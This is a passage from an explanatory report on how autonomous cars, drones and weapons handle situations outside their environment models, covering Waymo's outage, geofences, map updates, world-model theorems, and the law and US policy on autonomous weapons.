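Remote help depends on requests arriving at different times. If 829 cars each need one minute of help during a day, and the requests are evenly spaced, one arrives every 104 seconds and a single person could handle them all. If all 829 requests arrive at once, 70 people need about 12 minutes to get through them. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country in March 2026, according to KQED. This is the same problem as the hundred drones with a shared blind spot, except that the cars share a cause for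 needing help rather than a fault.

Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, but it also removes some of the human checks the company had added for safety. The alternative is to keep spare staff for emergencies. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added. Cummings told Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would not help cars that have lost their mobile connection, which need a fallback that works without human help, such as pulling into a side street before stopping.

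Since 1 July 2026, California law has required operators to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that three days later, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours. The company said that several had run out of battery in the heavy traffic. In November, several more stalled on flooded streets after heavy rain (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

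These events were all easy to foresee. San Francisco holds fireworks every year, and the city says in its filing that power cuts and earthquakes will certainly happen, whether or not companies call them edge cases. The city asks regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. An exercise with a few hundred simulated requests would probably have revealed the shortage of remote staff.

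### Aircraft, boats and weapons out of contact

Other machines may not be able to stop. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. If it loses contact, it can circle, fly home or land, but each option depends on a part of the model that may have failed. Circling uses fuel, flying home requires knowing its position and a clear route, and landing requires ground with nobody on it. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs down.

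A boat can stop its engine, but wind and current keep moving it. At 2 km/h it drifts 12 km in six hours, perhaps into a shipping lane or onto rocks. Holding its position takes power and a working navigation system. An underwater vehicle can often surface to regain satellite positioning and radio contact, unless there is ice or a ship overhead.

Some newer systems try to choose a fallback that suits the circumstances. FORTRESS, which Hodge and colleagues describe, uses large pretrained models to propose fallbacks while a robot is moving, and accepts a plan if it avoids known kinds of failure. This is more flexible than a fixed rule such as "stop" or "return", but the safety check still relies on a list of failures that somebody has already identified.

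For a weapon, the closest equivalent to stopping is to hold fire. That is usually the right choice for a drone that can't determine whether a van is military, since the van will probably still be there for someone else to examine. But the drone carries a warhead and still has to come down somewhere. If the software controlling a ship's anti-missile gun can't distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft, holding fire may let a missile sink the ship, while firing may kill the pilot of a friendly aircraft. No fallback is safe in both cases, and the crew may have only seconds to identify the object.

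An enemy can also trigger a weapon's fallback behaviour on purpose. If a drone returns to base whenever it loses its radio link, an enemy can stop its attack by jamming the link, and may find its operators by following it home. If the drone is programmed to keep attacking instead, jamming no longer stops it, but its operators cannot call off a mistaken attack while the link is jammed.

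## Restricting the environment or building systems that generalise

A fallback limits the harm once a system has encountered something it cannot handle. Developers can also make such encounters rarer by confining the system to places and conditions that its environment model describes well, or by building a system that needs less description of its environment in advance.

### Geofences and weather limits

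A geofence is a map boundary, enforced by software, that a vehicle may not cross. In the failure formula, a geofence or a weather limit lowers the share *pᵢ* of certain kinds of situation without changing the failure probabilities *fᵢ*. For example, the car encounters fewer floods but is just as likely to fail when it encounters one.

In the hypothetical city with poor drains, 100 situations in a million are flooded roads, and the car fails about 11 times per million situations. If the company parks its cars on rainy days, it gives up a tenth of its trips and avoids 90 of the 100 floods. Of the original million situations, 900,000 remain, and 10 of them are floods. Floods now cause 1 failure and ordinary situations cause 0.9. That is 1.9 failures in 900,000 situations, or about 2.1 per million, which is about four-fifths lower than before.

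This works because somebody already knew that floods were a problem and that rain predicts them. Nobody can deliberately exclude a hazard that nobody has thought of, although keeping to a small, quiet area will exclude many of these by chance. A rule about rain also doesn't prevent the 10 remaining floods, since a burst water main can flood a street on a sunny day.

Conditions can also change during a journey. If every trip lasts 30 minutes and trips start at a steady rate, two-thirds of the cars on the road at any moment have more than 10 minutes left to drive. A storm that arrives with 10 minutes' warning will catch all of those cars unless they cut their trips short. A car therefore has to cope with somewhat worse weather than it is allowed to set out in, at least for long enough to reach a good place to stop. In war, limits on how far and how long a weapon may search similarly restrict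 the environment it operates in.

### Maps that go out of date

A detailed map lets a car look up things it would otherwise have to work out, such as which of four traffic lights applies to its lane. This prevents a large class of perception errors as long as the map is right.

Suppose a fleet of autonomous cars passes each place in a city ten times a day. If staff resurvey the city every 30 days, a street change that matters to a driver stays off the map for 15 days on average, and cars pass it about 150 times with the wrong map. If the first car to notice the change reports it to the others, as Waymo's cars do, only one car has the wrong map when it gets there.

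Sharing map updates between cars removes more than 99% of the exposure to outdated maps, but one car still has to encounter each change first. With five changes a day, this happens 1,825 times a year, and each time the car has to rely on what its sensors detect. If it misreads the change, it has nothing useful to report, and the next car may make the same mistake. Even a company with excellent maps therefore needs cars that can drive safely where the map is wrong.

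### Sites built for machines

A warehouse operator can restrict the environment more than a taxi operator can, because it controls the site. In many automated warehouses, robots carry shelves across a fenced floor and find their position from markers on the ground. The operator decides who may enter and which objects may be there, and removes any others, so it can list nearly everything a robot might encounter.

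People remain the main source of unpredictability in a restricted environment, since somebody has to repair a robot or pick up a fallen box. Farrell and colleagues discuss a case study from a robotics competition set in a simulated warehouse. While the robots worked, researchers used a monitoring program to check one rule about the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker.

A site that is closed to the public can also be hard to operate in. Another of their cases is a drone that inspects underground mines. It meets no cyclists or pedestrians, but it has no satellite positioning and may lose its radio signal. In the worst case, an accident could start a fire or an explosion. Its developers concentrated on making it retrace its path and land by itself after a failure.

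Farrell and colleagues conclude that most deployed autonomous systems work under substantial constraints. Some constraints restrict the surroundings, such as the fence around a solar farm where a maintenance robot works. Others restrict the people involved. For example, an experimental hospital triage assistant takes input from real clinicians, but its developers have not yet evaluated it with real patients. Farrell and colleagues consider many of these limits deliberate, sensible choices that make a system safe enough to deploy and certify.

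This finding comes from a June 2024 workshop of 30 participants and from 11 case studies, several of them prototypes or research exercises. It is informed opinion about deployed systems rather than a survey of them, but it agrees with the better-documented examples, such as taxis in surveyed cities and guns that defend ships. If it is right, most of the good safety record of autonomous machines comes from restricted settings and is weak evidence of their safety in open ones.

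Restricting the environment also doesn't stop change. One group at the workshop scored the case studies from 0 to 5 on several characteristics, including how much the group expected the environment, requirements or software to change. The scores are subjective, but the group gave every case a 2 or 3 for expected change, even those in controlled settings.

### Extending the limits

Few companies want to stay inside their first geofence. Weyns and Andersson describe the extension of a system's operational design domain as a union of two sets:

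new domain = original domain ∪ added conditions

They separate this from adjustments within the existing domain. Their wireless sensor network can raise its transmission power when interference grows, an adjustment its designers planned for, though it shortens battery life from 5–8 years to 1–3. Raising the network's top speed from 30 to 40 packets a second requires a change to the system, such as a new way of switching radio settings, and people still have to direct such changes. Similarly, a driverless car can slow down in rain within its existing domain, but one that has never driven on snow needs a change to the system to do so.

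Weyns and Andersson propose systems that would one day extend themselves. Such a system would detect that it had left its domain, go to a safe state, and fetch a new component whose data sheet covered the new conditions. They call the design exploratory and partly speculative. A data sheet can list only the conditions its author thought of, so the proposal passes the problem of incomplete lists on to the people who write the data sheets.

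Taking the union also assumes that the extension leaves the original domain intact. If developers retrain a car's network on snow, its behaviour on dry roads may change too, so they have to test it on both. Weyns and Andersson allow for this, noting that a change can alter existing parts of a domain as well as add to it.

### Building a map on the way

Simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, lets a robot map a place while moving through it. The robot needs to know its own position to put a wall on the map, but it uses the walls to work out that position. The software therefore estimates the positions of the robot and the walls together, choosing those that best fit all the measurements so far.

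Suppose a robot drives around a square of four corridors, each 100 metres long, and measures distance by counting wheel turns. Small errors accumulate, and when it returns to the start, its calculated position is 4 metres off. If the software recognises the starting point, it can treat the 4 metres as accumulated error and spread the correction over the route, 1 metre per corridor if all four are equally uncertain. Engineers call this loop closure. But if the software mistakes two distant corridors that look alike for the same one, it distorts a good map to join them.

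DARPA tested the method in its Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Kentucky. Teams sent robots into a course of tunnels, caves and underground rooms they had never seen. They had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks and mannequins, and scored a point for each one they identified and located to within 5 metres. The two best teams scored 23 points each, and a team called CERBERUS won on a tie-break.

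That is impressive for machines with no prior map and one human supervisor per team. The 17 missing points are hard to interpret, because a robot can run out of time or get stuck even when its map is accurate. The challenge was also open only in that the teams didn't know the layout. DARPA had told them beforehand which types of object to look for, and no one was trying to deceive the robots.

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) replaces a geometric map made in advance. It doesn't identify what the robot has found or predict what a person will do next. A driverless car with perfect SLAM would have an accurate outline of a burning car or a loose horse, but would still need a way to choose a response.

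### Brooks and the world as its own model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that designers should stop trying to give robots a complete internal model of the world. A robot could keep consulting its sensors instead, because "the world is its own best model".

His evidence came from autonomous driving. In the 1980s DARPA funded a vehicle to follow a paved road in daylight using cameras. Early versions tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and then plan a path along it. They failed because the software could not recover accurate models from the images, and some of its results were absurd. Two teams then dropped the model. Their software found the road in the image and steered to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully.

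Brooks built his own robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, that ran side by side with no central model. He wanted them to work just as well when visitors walked through or somebody moved the furniture. The design avoids the problem of outdated maps because the robots store no floor plan.

Critics often took him to reject internal representation altogether. He mentions this complaint in a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of his ideas. His robots could, however, store some information about the past. He objected to a single, detailed, central description of the world that everything else in the robot depended on.

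The approach is weakest when sensors cannot detect the relevant facts. More frequent sensor readings would not have helped the Waymo taxi that moved off when traffic hid a police officer, because every reading would have shown a clear intersection. The taxi needed to store some information about the officer, which amounts to a small model of its environment.

### Training in many simulated worlds

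Developers can also train a system in many simulated worlds that differ at random in lighting, textures, friction and sensor noise. The training rewards whatever behaviour does best on average across these worlds. Developers hope the system will then handle the real world as one more variation.

Road friction shows both the benefit and the drawback of training a system on varied conditions. A car travelling at 15 metres per second stops in about 14 metres if it can brake at 8 m/s², but needs about 56 metres on packed snow, where it manages 2 m/s². A system trained only on dry roads will leave too little room on snow. A system trained on both, but unable to tell them apart, has to leave 56 metres everywhere, which makes it safe but slow. Varied training is fully useful only if the system can also work out which condition it is in, for example from how the tyres respond to light braking.

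Randomisation also covers only the factors that somebody made variable. If the simulator's friction is fixed, a billion random runs will never include ice.

Drone racing is the best-known success. Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, learned to race mostly in simulation, and its builders then used data from real flights to correct the simulator. They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single forward-facing camera, beat human champions at an event in Abu Dhabi.

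These drones react faster and fly more precisely than people, in conditions where a small error means a crash. But the course and gates stay the same every lap, and Swift's builders warned that it could fail if the surroundings looked different from those in training, for instance under different lighting. Racing shows that simulation training can produce superhuman skill in a narrow domain. The Subterranean Challenge tested a broader ability, at a much lower level of skill.

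Generative simulators such as the Waymo World Model depend less on a list of factors, but they have the same gaps as the video they learn from. People film tornadoes and elephants because they are spectacular, but few would film a faded temporary lane marking at dusk, even though such markings may cause more accidents.

### Driving without a detailed survey

An end-to-end driving model is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a path. It doesn't need to assign each object to a category defined by an engineer. Assigning categories this way did harm in the Uber crash, where each new label for Elaine Herzberg erased the record of her movement. A trained network can still lose such information, and its developers will have more trouble finding where it was lost.

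Tesla and the British company Wayve both build driving software designed to work without a detailed survey of every street. If this succeeds, entering a new city becomes much cheaper. Demonstrations with a person at the wheel can show that the car handles ordinary traffic in many places, but they provide little evidence about rare harm. If a company drives 100 miles in each of 100 new cities without a failure, the rule of three implies that its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 miles. The American rate of reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used is 77 per 100 million miles, about 390 times lower.

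Waymo combines both remedies. It limits its cars to surveyed streets and relies on learned models for whatever the survey can't capture. Its expansion to Denver will test those models, because the cars will have to drive on snow and an accurate map isn't enough for that.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems address whether a system can do without a model of its environment. The more recent is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot achieve a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works.

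*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticises the use of "world model" for several different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues define it as an estimate, for every state and every action, of the probability *P* of each possible next state.

The proof recovers a model of the environment from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a delivery robot has to cross an icy bridge 100 times and slips on 20% of crossings. A tester gives it an either-or goal: turn left and then slip at most *k* times, or turn right and then slip more than *k* times. A competent robot picks whichever is likelier, so it turns right when *k* is 19 or lower and left when *k* is 20 or higher. The tester can estimate the slipping rate at about 20% by changing *k* and watching which way the robot turns. Repeating this for every state, action and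 result gives a complete model, even if nobody can find anything resembling one inside the robot.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals it can pursue, and let *δ* be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

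so the model gets more accurate as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often.

Richens and colleagues also tried this on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals, although the theorem does not cover such agents.

The theorem does not cover agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action, and these agents need not contain any such model. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind give no information about the probabilities.

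### The assumptions

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, whose probabilities never change, and in which every state is reachable from every other. Nearly everything that makes a street or a battlefield open violates one of these assumptions. The agent can't observe a child hidden behind a van. Probabilities change when new scooters appear or pedestrians learn to step out in front of robotaxis. Permanent damage makes some states unreachable, because a drone that has hit a wall can't fly again.

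*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the conditions on this list. It covers partly observed environments and agents that choose at random, provided the agents fall less than 50% short of the best possible performance. It also shows that agents with a much smaller set of goals already contain a world model. The environment still has to be finite and unchanging.

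*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), an earlier paper, deals with change more directly. It proves that, in almost all decision problems of the type studied, an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment shifts, without retraining, must have learned what causes what. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the causal model that can be recovered from its choices is slightly less accurate.

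For example, a car might learn from its training data that roads are slippery when pedestrians carry umbrellas. This rule works in rain but fails when a street-cleaning lorry soaks the road on a dry day. To choose the right speed in both cases, the car must have learned that water, not umbrellas, makes the road slippery. Richens and colleagues later concluded that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

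This theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which fits reading an X-ray better than merging into traffic, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop the condition. The agent also has to cope with a very large set of shifts, and the proof lets it know which shift has occurred. The most important restriction here is that the shifts only change the values of variables already in the environment. A new kind of vehicle on the road adds a new variable, which Richens and Everitt note does not fit naturally into their framework.

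### Rare events in the theorem

An agent can be competent at many goals without knowledge of rare events. The error limit shrinks more slowly than the event's probability *P*, so for a rare event the limit can be many times larger than *P*. The table applies the formula to an agent whose performance is at most 10% below the best possible.

| True probability of an event | Largest error if *n* = 101 | *n* needed to know the probability to within a tenth of its value |
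|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 percentage points | about 220 |
| 1% | 1.5 percentage points | about 22,000 |
| 1 in a million | 150 in a million | about 220 million |

An agent that handled goals of 101 steps very well could therefore treat both the 1% event and the one-in-a-million event as impossible. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so the agent might estimate these probabilities more accurately, but its competence wouldn't prove that it does. Richens and colleagues also conclude that such agents need only learn the more common transitions.

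The theorem links broad skill to a good model of ordinary events, but most failures in the road record came from unusual ones, in the heavy tail. A car could drive well on every journey its developers test and still have no information about a hazard it will meet once in 10 million miles.

### What is left of Brooks's position

The theorems count against the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that all intelligent behaviour can arise without learning a model of the world. Under the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, an agent that achieves many goals requiring long sequences of steps has learned such a model, whether or not its designers intended it to.

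His advice to engineers holds up much better. The model in the theorem is implicit in the agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. A robot with no stored map and no planning software could satisfy the theorem. The theorem also exempts agents that aim only at immediate results, which covers much of what Brooks's robots did, such as avoiding a chair or staying on the road. Emergency braking is similar. The exemption does not cover a taxi that has to cross a city, obey a hidden police officer and find a legal place to stop, because those goals are longer-term.

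Richens and colleagues also infer that if broad competence requires an accurate model, then training a broadly competent agent is at least as hard as learning the model, and nobody can guarantee that the agent will generalise in an environment too open or complex to model. It would have to keep learning during use, and could learn only as fast as it gained experience. That is tolerable when the mistakes it learns from are minor, such as hitting a pothole, but not when they are fatal crashes. The inference goes beyond their theorem, which covers only closed environments, but they reasonably expect more realistic ones to make the problem harder.

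### Whether wider training removes rare failures

Supporters of restriction can point to results from companies that limit their cars to certain streets and weather. These companies know roughly what conditions their cars will meet, so test miles resemble miles in service and the rule of three applies. If something goes wrong, they can change the limits the same day. This isn't possible for a system that is supposed to work everywhere, and nobody can say where such a system's competence ends.

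Supporters of generalisation can reply that even restricted systems need to generalise. However small the geofence, a car can be the first to reach a changed junction or get caught in a sudden storm, and both put it outside the conditions its developers described. Restriction is also useless in the places where people most need machines to go, such as collapsed buildings. One general skill, such as stopping for any solid object, can cover rare hazards that no list of exclusions would include.

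Each side can accept most of what the other says, but they disagree about whether training a system on more varied experience removes rare failures or only moves them to other rare situations. If it removes them, companies can lift the restrictions as their systems improve. If it only moves them, the total number of rare failures hardly falls, and each new version has weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

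The evidence so far is mixed, partly because it measures different things. Waymo's low injury rates on city streets suggest that its training and safeguards have removed far more failures than they have created. The developer of KataGo, a Go program, trained it against one kind of attack, and new attackers found others. Moving failures to rarer situations is still an improvement in traffic, but it may be worth very little in war, because the enemy looks for those situations.

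Developers could test whether extra training generalises by withholding some rare scenes from it. Suppose they collect 200 kinds of rare scene, and a car fails in 80 of them. They pick 100 kinds at random for training and withhold the rest, so the car initially fails in about 40 of each group. If it later fails in 5 of the trained kinds and 38 of the withheld ones, the training has fixed only particular faults. If failures in the withheld group also fall, say to 12, the car has learned something that applies to kinds of scene it wasn't trained on.

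They would also have to rerun ordinary scenes to look for new faults. If the 200 kinds are equally common and together make up 10 in every million situations, the better of the two results lowers failures from 4 to about 0.85 per million situations. An increase from 1 to 5 failures per million in ordinary driving would more than cancel that gain.

Even a good result on the withheld scenes would probably overstate the system's reliability somewhat, because people thought of all 200 kinds of scene, and the kinds nobody thought of may be stranger.

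## The rules on how well a weapon's user must know the environment

A taxi company chooses its geofences and weather limits mainly for engineering reasons. An army that sends an autonomous weapon into an area also has legal duties towards the people there, which its commanders cannot carry out without knowing something about the area.

### What a commander has to foresee

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts three basic duties that it contains:

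- Distinction: a commander may attack fighters and military objects, but not civilians or civilian objects, and may not use a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target.
- Proportionality: a commander may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precautions: a commander must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it turns out not to be.

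Each duty requires a forecast of what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby. If the weapon chooses its own target hours after launch, the commander has to make that forecast for every place it might strike.

The law doesn't require certainty. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their aim point. A commander could still draw a circle of that radius on a map and estimate how many people lived inside it. An autonomous weapon may hit within a metre of whatever it selects, but the uncertainty is about what it will select. That depends on which objects are in the area, so a circle around an aim point doesn't describe it.

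Proportionality also concerns expected harm, so the law judges commanders on what they knew or should have found out rather than on the result. This makes it easy to leave unforeseeable failures out of the judgement. UNIDIR's finding that such failures are inevitable suggests a stricter approach, in which commanders allow for some rate of unexplained errors even without knowing what form they will take.

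### The same weapon in three places

The Harpy can spend two and a half hours searching for radars that match a stored signature. Suppose its explosion endangers everyone within 30 metres, an area of about 2,800 square metres. The population densities in the table are illustrative.

| Place | Civilians per square kilometre | Average number of civilians within 30 metres of a strike |
|---|---|---|
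| Open sea | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| Evacuated front line | 2 | 0.006 |
| Inhabited town | 5,000 | 14 |

Far out at sea, the commander has little to find out. If only warships carry the targeted type of radar, nearly everything the Harpy could attack is military. The commander mainly has to check whose warships are there, because several navies may buy the same radar, and a neutral frigate would match the signature as well as an enemy one.

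Conditions can be even simpler under water. CAPTOR, a mine that the United States introduced in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. CNAS considers the risk of a wrong attack to have been extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

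At the average population density on the evacuated front line, about one strike in 180 would endanger somebody. But people who stay behind tend to shelter together. An average of two people per square kilometre could mean forty people in one cellar in every 20 square kilometres, and a mobile radar may stop right outside it. Russia and Ukraine also both use Soviet-designed air defence systems, so a stored signature could match a friendly radar. A commander could probably justify the attack with recent evidence that the area is empty and no friendly radar is operating there, but the justification weakens as that evidence gets older.

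In the town, the Harpy could satisfy the rule of distinction and still break the rule of proportionality. The radar it finds may be a lawful target, but the radio signal is the same whether the radar is in an empty yard or beside a full school. The average of 14 people doesn't help much when the true number could be 0 or 200. To judge the attack, the commander would have to know where the radar will be when the Harpy finds it. A commander who knew that could aim an ordinary missile at the spot and would have little reason to use the Harpy.

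### A ban, new limits or the existing law

The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies may use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. Under such rules, the Harpy could hunt warships at sea for a limited time but could not search a town.

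It is hard to decide what should count as unpredictable under this proposal. In the ICRC's broad sense, which concerns the outcome, every Harpy is unpredictable, even in mid-ocean. The prohibition would cover anywhere from very few of the weapons that search for their own targets to almost all of them, depending on how strictly it is read. The treaty would need a test based on the range of possible effects, such as whether every object the weapon might attack in the permitted area would be a lawful target.

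The United States and Russia hold that existing law is sufficient. On this view, the law already requires a commander who cannot foresee what the Harpy will do over a town to keep it away, so a new treaty would add nothing. Supporters of autonomy also expect it to save civilians. CNAS reports that mistaken identification led to about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes. It adds that better software might have prevented the American warship *Vincennes*, whose commanders were overloaded with information, from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killing all 290 people on board.

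The Afghan figure shows plenty of room for improvement, but it does not show that software would do better. The argument from existing law also has a practical weakness, because each army judges for itself, mostly in secret, whether it knows enough about its weapon and the surroundings. If the Ukrainian reports about the V2U are right, Russia judged that it could send such a drone to search for targets over a village.

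In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) also rejects a ban. She argues that it would be impractical because weapons use the same AI as smart-home devices and aircraft route planning. This is a weak objection, since a treaty can prohibit a use without prohibiting the technology. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states are discussing autonomous weapons, already has a protocol against blinding laser weapons, and surgeons and surveyors still use lasers. Her stronger reason is the limited participation in the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

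She thinks that weapons move too fast for people to supervise them properly, so the safeguards have to come before use. She asks governments to build physical test ranges, agree on shared and specific test protocols, and have people certify military AI. She insists on physical tests because the worst failures of driverless cars appeared only on real streets. Ranges are expensive, but several countries and private companies could share the cost and the results. A range would help an army measure how often a weapon confuses a lorry with a missile launcher, but it could not reproduce a town full of people or tactics an enemy has not used before.

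Cummings is most worried about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, because it can give different outputs for the same input and cannot reliably check its own work. She cites a 2023 paper in which the best result on tests of spatial reasoning was 53%, but later systems are much more capable. Her case for physical testing doesn't depend on that figure.

Anthropic, which develops such models and supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, has taken a similar position on their reliability. It fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 because it insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons". It wanted people to make the final decision to use force, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The company's position deserves some weight because a supplier rarely argues that its product is unfit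 for a customer's purpose. But it concerns AI models of the kind Anthropic sells and has little bearing on simpler weapons such as the Harpy.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which addresses the problem of incomplete models quite directly. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic environments, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

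Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A modified version needs new approval if its intended environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. An American version of the Harpy approved for use over the open sea would therefore presumably need another review for use over land. Before approving a weapon for use, officials must also confirm that someone is monitoring the environment for changes and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

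The directive's definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so developers must count mistakes that nobody foresaw. They must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, but the directive doesn't give a number for a tolerable failure rate. If one wrong attack in 10,000 were acceptable, developers would need 30,000 trials in realistic conditions without a wrong attack, by the rule of three, and few weapons programmes could afford that many.

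The rule about breaking off also has a gap. A weapon can easily detect that its time has run out, but it may not detect that the vehicle it is tracking is a school bus. In that case it would attack the bus while staying within its time limit and the permitted area.

The senior review does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases or ships from attack by targeting objects such as incoming missiles and aircraft, although these systems must still pass realistic tests. Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would fall into this group. The directive excludes mines completely, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (listed in AGORA).

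A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so needs no senior review, if its users intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons in service can act autonomously but are used as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy. An army could change how it uses such a weapon without changing any hardware. The directive requires specific approval for that change, so the protection depends on people following the procedure.

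### The directive's status in late 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending when Tan wrote on 24 July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since then, but it is unclear whether it has approved one internally.

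The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which may conflict with its demand for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and robust. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This is demanding because developers would have to test a weapon in conditions they did not design it for. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if money is available, but the range appears in a plan for computing facilities, so it may not be the physical testing ground that Cummings has in mind.

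A week after the order, Gallego (2026), an American senator, warned the defence secretary that a rapid update could compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Other senators have tried to make the directive's main phrase more specific, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without defining them. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal under which weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Records from a loitering munition that has destroyed itself would be valuable, but they would survive only if it had already transmitted them.

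A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some idea of how closely military projects follow existing guidance. It covered officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is tiny, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The audit also measured them against a 2021 memo on responsible AI rather than Directive 3000.09. Even so, a military that does not monitor a system in use cannot tell when the environment has changed enough to require new tests.

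### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the American armed forces also revised their doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. The document is unpublished, so outsiders know only the passages that Bloomberg News reported. The document says that a person currently initiates each action, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

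These passages come from a chapter about the future, and Bloomberg doesn't report that they authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and says commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department always keeps a person in the loop for critical operational decisions.

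Moving from initiating attacks to monitoring them would change what a commander has to know and when. A person who initiates an attack can delay it until someone has checked the target, whereas a person who monitors has to recognise a mistake before the weapon strikes. Scharre's argument about supervisors who cannot keep up applies here. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might help by automatically comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. This could catch a school that is already on a map, but not a family that moved into an empty warehouse last week.

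### The treaty talks

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2019 they agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions about using these weapons, according to CNAS. This agreement does not settle how much the responsible person must know before launching an attack.

In 2026, the convention's group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, the Turkish outlet A News reports. In November, a review conference in Geneva gave the group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and to recommend its legal form in 2028. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

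In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want. A News writes that the United States and Russia were reportedly among those that opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" that keeps a binding treaty possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and A News reports that it again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

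The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If this timetable and the diplomats' both hold, the command will be operating before the experts recommend whether any new rules should bind it.

### Whether limits on area and time can replace knowledge

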